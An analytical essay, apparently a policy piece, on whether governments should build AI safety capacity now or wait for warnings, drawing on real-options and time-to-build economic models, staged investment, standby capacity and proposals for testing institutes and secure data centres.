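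Acemoglu and Lensman find that, surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. They assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid progress increases the potential damage. A short delay also sacrifices less when progress is rapid, because most of the benefits lie further in the future. Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly if they bore only part of the damage. As remedies, Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes and temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors.

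This model assumes that people learn simply because time passes. But Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people discover harms only by using AI widely, they learn nothing by waiting, and learning generally favours faster adoption. In a 2024 draft, Gans compares learning over time with learning through use, both when adoption can be reversed and when it cannot. The next table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best initial rate of adoption for optimists, who would adopt AI on present evidence, and pessimists, who would not.

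| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | Unchanged | Slower for an optimist, unchanged for a pessimist |

Someone who expects AI to do net harm might still adopt it sooner, to learn whether it is harmful. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 0.3 probability of also doing damage of 4 in each. Its expected value for one period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is, so they have a 0.7 chance of gaining 1 in the second. Without discounting, the total is −0.2 + 0.7, or 0.5, so adoption is worthwhile. If they could not stop, adopting it everywhere would be worth −0.4, and the best choice would be not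 to adopt it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if the technology is good or loses less if it is bad. Stopping at a smaller scale today preserves the option of staying there if bad news arrives.

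Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an "adaptive speed limit", a maximum scale for each date that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly. The regulator does not need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If a company more willing than society to take risks chooses to stay below the limit, its caution benefits society too. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, in a version of the model with a finite number of possible scales. Their earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

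Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm. They do not claim that AI needs a speed limit now.

### What an argument for capacity needs

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports slower adoption than companies would choose, and so does Koh and Sanguanmoo's. Gans's model supports it under some assumptions and counts against it under others. All three are mainly about how quickly to adopt the technology. None of them shows whether or when a government should pay for a test institute or a secure data centre.

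Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a dangerous technology may become safe over time, for instance through safety research or new laws, though less readily at larger scales. Slowing down then gives this more time to happen. But nobody in the model pays for the research or can speed it up by spending more.

Gans compares investments in the ability to limit harm, such as cybersecurity and faster-acting regulators, to insurance. These investments make AI adoption more worthwhile, but they also make learning about harms less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. A government that invests heavily in limiting harm therefore has less need to learn, whether by adopting AI early or by waiting. Gans also suggests making laboratory tests more accurate, which is much of what a test institute does.

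Anyone using these models to argue for safety capacity would first have to show which part of the models it changes. The capacity might reduce the damage, reveal it sooner, or make adoption easier to reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's inequality, halving η lowers the right-hand side as much as halving μ. With the illustrative figures above, μ would take almost nine years without a disaster to fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Tools that let hospitals and power companies quickly remove a dangerous AI system could therefore allow much earlier adoption, which gives people eager for AI's benefits a reason to fund safety capacity too.

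They would also need to show that the government should pay now instead of building those tools when a disaster happens. A government has less reason to hurry if it can slow adoption and use the extra time to build. Otherwise, it has to rely more on what it has already built.

In the numerical example, the loss from delay would have to exceed 7 to justify building now. That loss depends on how long the capacity takes to build and how likely the harm is to occur before it is ready.

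## How long building times reduce the value of waiting

McDonald and Siegel's model and the numerical example both assume that whoever waits can build instantly once the news arrives. People who would base the decision on lead time accept the case for waiting, but only for capacity that a government could finish in time after a warning. They want the government to start now on anything that takes longer.

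### The break-even lead time

In the example, building now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 15. Suppose now that construction takes time, and let q be the probability that the warning lead is longer than the lead time. After a warning, the government builds only if it can finish before the harm, and otherwise spends nothing. Waiting is then worth:

q × p(B − C) = 15q

This beats building now only if q is greater than 8/15, or about 0.53.

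How fast q falls as the lead time L grows depends on how long before the harm the warning comes. A simple assumption is that this interval follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 years, so the harm, if it has not yet struck, has the same chance of striking in each month after the warning. Then q = exp(−L/2), with L in years.

| Lead time L (years) | Chance q of finishing in time | Value of waiting | Better choice |
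|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 11.7 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.61 | 9.1 | Wait |
| 1.26 | 0.53 | 8.0 | Equal |
| 2 | 0.37 | 5.5 | Build now |
| 3 | 0.22 | 3.35 | Build now |

These figures slightly overstate the value of waiting, because they assume the government can tell after a warning whether it has enough time to build. If it could not tell and always built, it would sometimes waste the 10. Waiting would then be worth 18q − 3, and the break-even lead time would fall from 1.26 years to about one year.

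The size of the averted loss B did not affect whether the government should wait when construction was instant, but it has a large effect when the government might finish too late. The break-even chance of finishing in time is (pB − C)/[p(B − C)], which approaches 1 as B grows. With an averted loss of 600 instead of 60, the break-even lead time falls to about a month, and with 6,000 it falls to about three days.

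Those very short times come from the exponential distribution, which allows some warnings to arrive only days before the harm. If every warning came exactly two years ahead, the government could safely postpone anything that takes less than two years to build, however large the loss.

The break-even lead time also depends on p, the probability of the danger, so two people who agree on lead times and warnings can still disagree about whether to build now. If p is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the break-even lead time is about five months, and if p is 0.2, it is 3.2 years. If p is below one in six, building now has a negative expected value, so the government should wait even if it would probably finish too late.

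The example also assumes that capacity started today will be ready before the harm. If the probability of that is s, building now is worth 18s − 10. At s = 0.8 this is 4.4, and waiting is better whenever q exceeds 0.29. If s is below 0.56, building now loses money. A project that takes ten years is a poor response to a danger that may be three years away, whether the government starts it today or after a warning.

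### When uncertainty hastens investment

In the example, the danger is either real or not. In other models, a project's value drifts up and down while the firm decides, and economists who added a building time to such models reached opposite conclusions about the effect of uncertainty.

In Majd and Pindyck's 1987 model, a firm can spend only so much each year, so the project takes a minimum number of years and earns nothing until it is complete. The firm can halt the work if the expected value of the finished project falls, and resume later at no extra cost. Each instalment therefore buys an option to pay the next one. This makes the firm more cautious, and Majd and Pindyck warned that with even moderate uncertainty, a simple net present value rule could lead it to invest far too much. (Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*,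 report this as a warning about investing too little, which is the wrong way round.)

Bar-Ilan and Strange found in 1996 that uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner. *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018) explains that the firm in the 1996 model commits the money at the start, waits a fixed time for the project to be ready, and can abandon it afterwards if prices are too low.

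For example, a firm can pay 10 for a mine that will produce for one season, a year from now. After running costs, the season's output will be worth either 22 or 2, with equal probability. In a more uncertain market, it would be worth 32 or −8, with the same average. The table gives the expected profit without discounting.

| Plan | Output worth 22 or 2 | Output worth 32 or −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, with the right to abandon the mine | 2 | 6 |
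| Start now, without that right | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the price, if building is instant | 6 | 11 |
| Wait for the price, if building takes a year | 0 | 0 |

If building is instant, waiting is better than starting now in both markets, and its advantage grows from 4 to 5 as uncertainty increases. If building takes a year, a firm that waits to see the price misses the season, so starting now is better. Greater uncertainty then makes starting now more attractive, as long as the firm can close the mine instead of losing 8. If it can't close the mine, greater uncertainty adds no value because the larger loss cancels out the higher gain.

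Bernanke's bad news principle fails when building takes time. Good news hurts a firm that has not started building, because it cannot profit from the high price, while a firm that has started can limit the damage from bad news by abandoning the project. In Majd and Pindyck's model, the firm can pause construction but cannot close the finished project, so a wider range of prices does not raise the average value of what it is building.

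An algebraic error in the 1996 paper affected its numerical results, and Aguerrevere corrected it two years later. In the corrected model, according to Marmer and Slade, the price at which the firm invests can rise and then fall as uncertainty increases, or fall and then rise.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, changed Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it had an exact solution. In this version, if the lag is short, uncertainty always discourages investment, as in standard theory. If the lag is long enough, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, so when uncertainty is already high, a further increase makes firms invest sooner. A longer lag widens the range over which this happens. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, add that a longer lag on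 its own makes a firm demand more before it invests, unless the project is sufficiently reversible or its value is growing fast enough.

Marmer and Slade tested the idea on 340 American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. Building a processing plant took about two years on average, and a company could postpone or abandon a mine when copper prices fell. Companies were more likely to go ahead when prices had recently been volatile. When the standard deviation of yearly price changes was ten percentage points higher, the price at which they would go ahead was lower by about 12 percent of the average copper price. The result held when Marmer and Slade assumed building times of one or three years instead of two, and when they allowed for wars, cartels and new technology. However, they had to infer the date of each decision from the mine's opening date, and studies of other industries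 disagree with their result. For example, greater uncertainty discouraged companies from drilling oil wells and expanding refineries, but those are smaller projects than opening a mine, and drilling is much quicker.

Safety capacity can resemble either model. A research programme that depends on yearly grants is close to Majd and Pindyck's, since a government can stop paying at any time, whereas a contract for a secure data centre is closer to Bar-Ilan and Strange's. A government that closes a laboratory that proves unneeded loses only what it has already spent, but it has to be willing to close it. In American commercial construction, developers abandon about a third of projects during planning but complete more than 99 percent of those that reach construction, according to research that Jeon and Nishihara (2025) cite in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*.

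### A planner who dislikes both shortage and surplus

A mining company compares profits. The electricity company in Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, has a task more like a safety agency's. It cannot use prices to manage demand, so it tries to meet whatever demand arises at the lowest cost. Too little capacity is expensive and so is too much. Bar-Ilan and colleagues use these figures:

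- A new plant costs $100 million, plus $1,000 for each kilowatt of capacity.
- A shortage costs $250 a year for each missing kilowatt.
- A surplus costs $100 a year for each unused kilowatt.
- Demand grows by 350 megawatts a year on average, with random fluctuations.
- The discount rate is 5 percent.

Every plant has the same fixed cost, so building a few large plants is cheaper than building many small ones. The company therefore waits until its spare capacity falls to a trigger level, then orders enough to raise it to a target.

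When plants take years to build, the company must also account for the plants it has already ordered. Bar-Ilan and colleagues prove that it can do so with a single number, its "committed capacity", which is everything in operation plus everything under construction. If a plant takes eight years to build, every plant now under construction will be running by the time one ordered today can open. Today's order therefore doesn't depend on whether work on those plants began last month or will finish next month. The proof assumes that plants last forever and that the company finishes everything it starts. If it can cancel projects, committed capacity is only an upper limit on what it will have.

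The company should then compare its committed capacity with the demand it expects when a new plant would open. If the lead time is eight years, demand will grow by 2,800 megawatts on average before the plant opens. By the paper's figures, the company should order a plant while its committed capacity still exceeds today's demand by about 2,200 megawatts. Officials should likewise order another testing laboratory before the existing one is overworked. If the need for tests doubles every year and a laboratory takes two years to set up, they should plan for four times today's need.

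Bar-Ilan and colleagues then compare lead times of one and eight years. The next table shows the effect of raising the standard deviation of yearly demand growth from 10 to 450 megawatts.

| Effect of greater uncertainty | Lead time of one year | Lead time of eight years |
|---|---|---|
| When the company orders a plant | About a year later | Slightly earlier |
| Size of each plant | Rises from 920 to 1,270 megawatts | Falls very slightly, from about 1,090 megawatts |
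| Average spare capacity | Rises from 44 to 133 megawatts | Rises from −20 to 292 megawatts |

If the company could build instantly, it could meet any jump in demand at once. Its only worry would be that demand might fall after it built a plant, so greater uncertainty would make it wait. That worry still dominates with a one-year lead time. With an eight-year lead time, an unexpected shortage can last for years, and ordering earlier is the only protection. The reason to order earlier then roughly cancels out the reason to wait. Bar-Ilan and colleagues compare the company's position to that of a firm that invests early to keep a competitor out of its market.

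If the discount rate is zero, the two effects cancel exactly once the lead time reaches a critical length:

L* = √( 2FU / [gS(S + U)] )

- F is the fixed cost of a plant.
- g is the average yearly growth in demand.
- S is the yearly cost of a one-kilowatt shortage.
- U is the yearly cost of one unused kilowatt.

If building a plant takes longer than L*, the company should order the same plants at the same levels of committed capacity as it would if demand were perfectly predictable. With the figures above, L* is 0.81 years. It rises to 1.69 years if a shortage costs no more than a surplus, and to 7.21 years if a shortage costs a tenth as much. If a shortage cost $2,500 per kilowatt instead of $250, L* would be about five weeks.

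In this model, a long lead time mostly removes the reason to postpone but does not create a strong reason to hurry. When building takes eight years, more uncertain demand leads the company to order only slightly earlier. Even long building times therefore give only weak support to the claim that uncertainty is a reason to rush. The claim that the need for safety capacity is too uncertain to justify starting depends on a result that holds for short building times.

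The electricity company's surpluses are temporary, since a 1,000-megawatt plant that nobody needs today will be fully used in about three years. A safety agency's equipment for dealing with a particular danger may stay idle forever if that danger proves unreal. The model therefore suits a test institute better than a facility for one suspected danger, because the institute's workload grows as companies release more AI systems.

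The other difference favours building early. An electricity company that runs short can buy power from its neighbours, and a shortage twice as large costs twice as much. A government without a way to contain a dangerous AI system may have nowhere to buy one, and the harm may not be proportional to the shortage, because one missing safeguard could account for most of it.

In the model, with no discounting and highly uncertain demand, cutting the lead time from 0.8 years to zero is worth about $12 million a year to the company, but cutting it from eight years to seven is worth nothing.

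### When the lead time or the odds are unknown

Builders seldom know how long their work will take. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor, which Jeon and Nishihara mention, was due in 2009 and was completed in 2022. They find that a firm should invest sooner if its building time is uncertain than if it is fixed at the same average, because uncertainty raises the present value of the income. Income that is equally likely to start after one year or after seven is worth more today than income that always starts after four, because the gain from finishing early is discounted less than the loss from finishing late.

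This result does not carry over to a project with a deadline. In the numerical example, waiting is worth 5.5 if the capacity always takes two years to build, and 7.1 if it is equally likely to take six months or three and a half years. But if every warning came exactly two and a half years before the harm, the same uncertainty would halve the value of waiting, from 15 to 7.5. An uncertain building time helps a government that would probably have been too late anyway, but hurts one that would have been in time.

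In the models so far, the investor knows the odds. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers an investor who does not know them and judges each plan by the worst odds that seem plausible. The investor pays a sunk cost, waits for a fixed lag, and then receives a single payment. This caution leads to earlier investment when there is no lag, because holding the option looks less attractive when its value may shrink, but it can lead to later investment when the lag is long.

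Delaney's example assumes a cost of 100, expected growth in the project's value of 10 percent a year, volatility of 20 percent and a discount rate of 20 percent. An investor who trusts these estimates and faces no lag should wait until the project is worth 235. An investor who fears that the value may shrink by 10 percent a year should invest once it reaches 116 if the payment is immediate, but should wait until it reaches 258 if the payment comes after eight years. The feared decline would reduce the payment throughout the lag, so the project must be worth more at the start.

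For safety capacity, whether a long lead time favours waiting or building now depends on what the government considers the worst case. A finance minister who most fears paying for something useless is like Delaney's investor, and a long lead time may be a reason to hold back. A minister who most fears a catastrophe would judge every plan by how it performs if the danger is real. In the numerical example, this means setting p to 1, so building now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 50q. Waiting is therefore worse if there is any chance of finishing too late.

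### Postponed projects pile up

In all these models, a single builder can manage any number of projects at once. Heyes and Kapur point out that a real organisation can carry out only so many, so a project it postpones this year will compete with next year's projects for the same people. The organisation may never return to the postponed project, or may do so only by delaying something more urgent.

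Their model starts from Arrow and Fisher's problem of whether to develop wild land. Suppose developing a plot would bring in 20 this year and another 20 later, while preserving it may turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing. A planner who could carry out any number of projects should postpone development if the chance that preservation is worth 100 exceeds 25 percent.

Now suppose a second plot will come up next year and the planner can develop only one plot a year. The second plot is equally likely to be half as large as the first or one and a half times as large, and its chance of being precious could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Heyes and Kapur's formula then raises the threshold to about 27 percent, so the planner should decide a little sooner to keep a "clear desk" for the second plot.

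The effect is small in this example. It grows if future projects are likely to be important, and shrinks if the planner would want to postpone them anyway. It disappears as the first plot becomes almost certain to be precious, because the planner would then drop the project and it would take up nobody's time next year.

Safety projects could face a worse backlog, because a single warning might make a government want all of them at once. Suppose it is considering two capacities, each with the costs and benefits of the numerical example and a one-year lead time, and the same warning would reveal the need for both. Its specialists can set up only one at a time after the warning, so the second would not be ready until two years after it.

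| Plan | First capacity | Second capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both until a warning | 9.1 | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| Build both now | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Build one now, leave the other until a warning | 8 | 9.1 | 17.1 |

Considered separately, each project is worth postponing, since 9.1 is more than 8, but postponing both is the worst of the three plans. The best plan is to build one now and keep the government's specialists free to build the other after a warning. If the two projects had different lead times, the government should start with the one that takes longer to build.

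## The case for staged investment and standby capacity

A government can also build part of a capacity now and decide later whether to finish it. It might pay for a design, a site and a small team, then wait for a warning before buying the expensive equipment. This first stage may show whether the rest is worth building, make it faster to finish, or both. A part-built project kept ready to expand is a form of standby capacity, like the vaccine plants that some governments pay to keep available between pandemics.

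### Learning by doing part of the work

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, study projects that an investor can stop after any stage. One of their examples is a seismic test that lets an oil company cancel a well if the result is bad. Suppose drilling would gain 50 with a probability of 0.2 and lose 20 otherwise, an average loss of 6. A test that reveals the outcome and costs 2 has a net value of 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8, so the company should pay for the test even though it should not yet drill.

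For research projects, which bring in nothing until every stage is complete, they derive a rule. The investor should continue as long as:

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

- C is the expected cost of the remaining stages.
- μ is the expected benefit of the finished project, before subtracting that cost.
- Y is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how uncertain the benefit is.

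The right-hand side is the average of Y over all values of at least μ. If the remaining stages will cost 10, the rule gives these limits:

| Uncertainty about the benefit, σ | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

An investor who had to commit to the whole project would require an expected benefit of 10 in every row. In the last row, the finished project would probably do harm, but continuing is still worthwhile because the investor can stop if no good news arrives. The rule assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly because it gives neat results, and other economists disagreed about whether uncertainty falls faster or more slowly.

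Uncertainty encourages early spending here, because the investor gets news only by doing the work. It has the opposite effect in McDonald and Siegel's model, where the firm gets news about its project while it waits.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, finds the same contrast when a project's cost is uncertain. Firms learn how difficult a project is only by working on it, but wages, prices and regulations change whether or not they build.

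His example of a difficult project has a first phase that costs $1. There is an even chance that this phase completes the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.8, less than its expected cost of $3. But the firm can stop if the project needs the second phase, so starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8, or $0.4.

In his other example, a project worth $3.2 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Starting now gains $0.2, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 0.5 × (3.2 − 2), or $0.6, on average.

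The first effect is modest unless the difficulty is very uncertain. Let s be the standard deviation of the cost divided by the expected cost. With no discounting, Pindyck's formulas imply that a firm should start even if the expected cost exceeds the project's value by up to s²/(1 + s²) of that value. This is about 6 percent if s is 0.25, 20 percent if s is 0.5, and 50 percent if s is 1.

Pindyck then estimated both effects for American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, about three years after the Three Mile Island accident. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435. If costs had been certain, a plant would have been worth starting at any cost up to $1,550, and uncertainty about the difficulty of construction raised that limit to as much as $1,881. But regulators kept changing the rules, and uncertainty about future rules lowered the limit to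 between $867 and $1,293, so the average plant was not worth starting. With the limit at $867, utilities would have been right to halt plants already 40 percent complete, if they could stop at no cost and resume later.

A secure data centre involves both technical and regulatory uncertainty. Engineers can build a prototype to learn how hard it is to keep out a hostile state's hackers. But they can't learn from it which security rules governments will adopt in three years, which is a reason to settle the rules before paying for the full building.

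### The numerical example in stages

Suppose the capacity in the numerical example takes three years to build. A first stage costs 2 and leaves 9 to pay later, so building in stages costs 11 in total, 1 more than building everything at once. In return, the government can finish within six months of a warning. Using the same distribution of warnings as before, the first stage is worth:

−2 + 0.3 × exp(−0.5/2) × (60 − 9) = −2 + 0.3 × 0.779 × 51 = 9.9

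Building everything now is worth 8, and waiting is worth 3.35. With the first stage in place, the government has a 78 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with 22 percent if it starts from nothing. If the danger turns out not to be real, the government loses 2 instead of the 10 it would have lost by building everything now.

The ranking changes if the first stage saves less time or costs money to maintain.

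| Plan | Time to finish after a warning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | None | 8.0 |
| Wait | 3 years | 3.35 |
| First stage now | 6 months | 9.9 |
| First stage now | 1 year | 7.3 |
| First stage now | 2 years | 3.6 |
| First stage now, plus upkeep of 0.4 a year for five years | 6 months | 7.9 |

Staging is worse than building everything now if the first stage leaves more than about ten months of work, and worse even than waiting if it leaves more than about 25 months.

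The last row understates the value of staging because it leaves out upkeep on finished capacity. If upkeep costs 0.2 a year for standby capacity and 1 a year for finished capacity, then after five years the first stage is worth 8.9, while building everything is worth 3, which is less than waiting.

If upkeep is ignored, the first stage is the best of the three plans for any probability of danger between about 7 and 39 percent, so people who disagree widely about the risk could agree to pay for it. But they would also have to agree roughly on the size of the loss. If the capacity would avert a loss of more than about 89, rather than 60, building everything now is better, because the first stage still leaves a 22 percent chance of finishing too late.

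So far, the first stage has only saved time. Suppose instead that it is a research project that costs 2 and saves no time. If the danger is real, the project has an even chance of detecting it immediately, early enough for the government to build the whole capacity. It never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the government waits for the usual warning. This plan is worth 7.2, about twice as much as waiting but a little less than building now. A first stage that detected half of real dangers and also cut the lead time to six months would be worth 11.6.

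*Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly concludes that, for firms adopting AI, a pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons are worth more than it costs. A firm gains little from a demonstration that teaches it only about a model that will soon be obsolete.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock apply this kind of reasoning to governments' ability to regulate AI. Their essay rests on four assumptions:

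- There is a real possibility that within ten years companies will develop "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to gain the benefits and limit the risks.
- Governments will have to exercise some oversight of a technology with such military importance.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

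Under the fourth assumption, the argument depends on how long each measure takes to put in place. But Winter and Bullock do not estimate these lead times or how much warning governments would get, so their essay does not show which measures are too slow to postpone.

They propose measures of several kinds:

- **Reporting:** Companies would send sensitive information about their models to a secure government office and publish the rest. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety plans.
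- **Whistleblower protection:** California's SB 53 protects only certain employees of AI companies, such as those who assess catastrophic risks. A federal law would also cover other employees who report a serious danger to the government, even if nobody has broken a law.
- **Testing:** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart receives about ten times as much.
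- **Flexible definitions:** An agency would decide which models count as "frontier" models and update the definition regularly. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.
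- **Security standards:** The government would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
- **Hiring:** Governments would pay experts more and recruit them faster. They might also set up a "reserve corps" of people from private companies who could advise them in an emergency.

The reserve corps is standby capacity in the strict sense, since its members would keep their ordinary jobs until the government needed them. Reporting, testing and whistleblower protection mainly provide information. Security standards prevent an irreversible loss, because a government can no longer control how people use a model once a foreign state has stolen its weights.

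In a July article, Bullock (2026) argues that the measures suit people with very different views. Someone who wants strict rules now should still prefer these measures to the present situation. AI companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a government that understands the technology can write narrower rules.

### Why the measures need prices

Winter and Bullock give no cost for any measure. In arguing for almost unlimited spending, they treat even a 5 percent chance of some benefit as enough to justify a measure.

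Whether it is enough depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of reducing the probability of a £1 trillion loss by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is £500 million, half its cost. If the loss were £100 trillion, the expected benefit would be £50 billion, 50 times the cost. Winter and Bullock clearly have losses on the larger scale in mind. If they are right about that scale, cost would be a poor reason for a government to refuse a useful test institute £66 million a year.

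But when the stakes are that high, almost every measure passes the test, so the test does not help a government choose between them. Suppose the government could instead spend the £1 billion on ten measures that cost £100 million each, and each has a 2 percent chance of the same improvement. If their effects add up, their combined expected benefit is £200 billion, four times as much for the same money. A government that ignored cost and compared only each measure's chance of success would choose the single £1 billion measure.

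*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives a rule for ranking uncertain alternatives when each has a cost to investigate and the investor will use only the best one. Each alternative has a reservation price, z, set so that the cost of investigating it equals the average amount by which its reward would exceed z. The investor should investigate the alternatives from highest z to lowest, stopping once a reward already found exceeds every remaining z.

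For example, the order in which a government should investigate two ways to monitor AI chips can depend on what each costs to investigate. One has a 20 percent chance of working and would then be worth 30, and the other has a 50 percent chance and would be worth 14. If each costs 1 to investigate, their reservation prices are 25 and 12, so the government should try the long shot first. If the long shot instead costs 4 to investigate, its reservation price falls to 10 and the government should try the other one first.

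A shortage of specialists also limits what a government can do. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important part of building capacity, and note that private companies can pay experts far more than governments do. A government with unlimited money would still have to decide whether its few specialists should test models, write security standards or read companies' reports.

### Whether anyone would stop

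Staging does well in the numerical example partly because the government always stops if the danger turns out not to be real. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that organisations often fail to stop when they should. Splitting one large payment into several small ones creates an option only if the investor can credibly stop paying.

Unlike most financial options, a research project has no expiry date. Its value also depends on what the researchers do, whereas the holder of a financial option can look up its value but can't change it. If the first attempt fails, the researchers can ask for more time, try another method or look for another use for their results. Nobody can prove that all of these would fail too, a problem that Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". Executives who oversee many projects may be content to drop one, but its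 managers have their careers invested in it. Staff at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for closure but that kept surviving.

A laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities is especially hard to close on these grounds. If it finds nothing, its director can say that the tests were too weak or that next year's models will be different, and may well be right.

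Suppose that, in the numerical example, the government might finish building the capacity even after the danger turns out not to be real. If the chance of this is more than about 30 percent, the first stage is worth less than building everything now. If the government is certain to finish, the first stage is worth only 3.6, barely more than waiting.

Adner and Levinthal recommend that organisations set milestones, deadlines and a narrow purpose before a project begins. They admit that a team that must stop on schedule may have to abandon a useful but unplanned discovery.

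McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that stopping is only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can also expand a project, shrink it or turn it to another purpose. They object to rigid criteria because what people learn during a project may change their view of what counts as failure. In their opinion, difficulty stopping projects calls for better management and does not show that the theory is wrong. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answer that this treats a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation. They argue that an organisation that makes projects easy to stop also gives up some freedom to explore.

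Later evidence gives some support to the worry about stopping. *Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) studied venture capital firms, which invest in young companies through successive rounds of funding. According to McGrath's summary on Thought Sparks, the firms became less likely to close a company for poor performance in later rounds, even though expected returns fell. McGrath, who had long advised firms to shut down failing projects ruthlessly, called the finding "sobering". A ministry would probably find stopping harder than these professional investors did, since they had a direct financial interest in it.

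Continuing can still be the right decision. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" after an investor has sunk the early costs. In the numerical example, a government that must either build everything or never build should start only if the probability of danger exceeds one in six. Once it has paid all but 3 of the cost, it should finish if the probability exceeds one in 20.

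The same reasoning applies to closing standby capacity. Suppose the government has paid for the first stage and can either keep it ready for another five years, at a total cost of 1, or close it and start from nothing if a warning comes. Keeping it is worthwhile unless the probability of danger falls below about 3.5 percent. A government should therefore be slower to close a cheap standby team than to cancel the large second stage. It could set a review date in advance and leave the decision to someone who does not run the laboratory, without listing every result that would justify closure.

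### Pressure to use the capacity

A government that stops spending at the right time may still misuse the capacity it has already built. If regulators look for things to regulate, the right to act becomes something close to an obligation. If the capacity brought a 10 percent chance of a needless restriction costing society 20 whenever the danger was unreal, the value of the first stage in the numerical example would fall by 1.4 to 8.5. The value of building everything now would fall by the same amount, while the value of waiting would not change.

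Winter and Bullock think an agency's skill at testing models is unlikely to help it oppress citizens. They suggest that the law should forbid officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They concede that reporting rules could become burdensome and that broad whistleblower protection might help employees take trade secrets. Their main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, including the White House in the United States.

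That safeguard may not help if the pressure comes from the White House. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees much of the technology industry. The reader thought an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will would struggle to build an expert staff.

Another reader liked that the proposal separates building capacity from deciding when to use it, but thought that deciding when to use it would be harder. Winter and Bullock partly address this with conditional rules, which would take effect only after a specified trigger, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. Such rules limit officials' discretion, since officials could neither act early nor ignore the trigger. But a trigger that legislators write today could become obsolete as quickly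 as SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have, and letting an agency update it would restore some of the discretion that the rule was meant to limit.

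## How much warning AI would give, and how long safety measures take

The calculations so far are based on a warning that comes two years before the harm on average, and on safety capacity that takes between six months and three years to build. Evidence on both is patchy. Some of the quicker measures have known start and finish dates, but there are only estimates for the slowest because nobody has completed one. There has also been no AI catastrophe, so researchers have to infer the length of a warning from smaller incidents and from how fast AI systems are improving.

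### How long the measures take

Building a data centre that could stop a hostile state from stealing an AI model is among the slowest safety measures proposed. RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for AI models in 2024. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, Level 3 keeps out criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and Level 5 should keep out the most capable states even when the theft is their top priority. In 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if national security depended on Level 5 protection tomorrow, the United States would still be "years away" from it.

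Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national effort that would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot centres for running trained models, then move to full-sized centres costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilot centres could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training, which would make them a form of standby capacity.

The SL5 Task Force, a group working on the highest level, set itself a similar deadline. It wants American laboratories to be able to adopt Level 5 within three years, according to *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. It also wants a company that has done the slow work in advance to be able to switch on full protection within six months of choosing to, the same interval as in the staged version of the numerical example.

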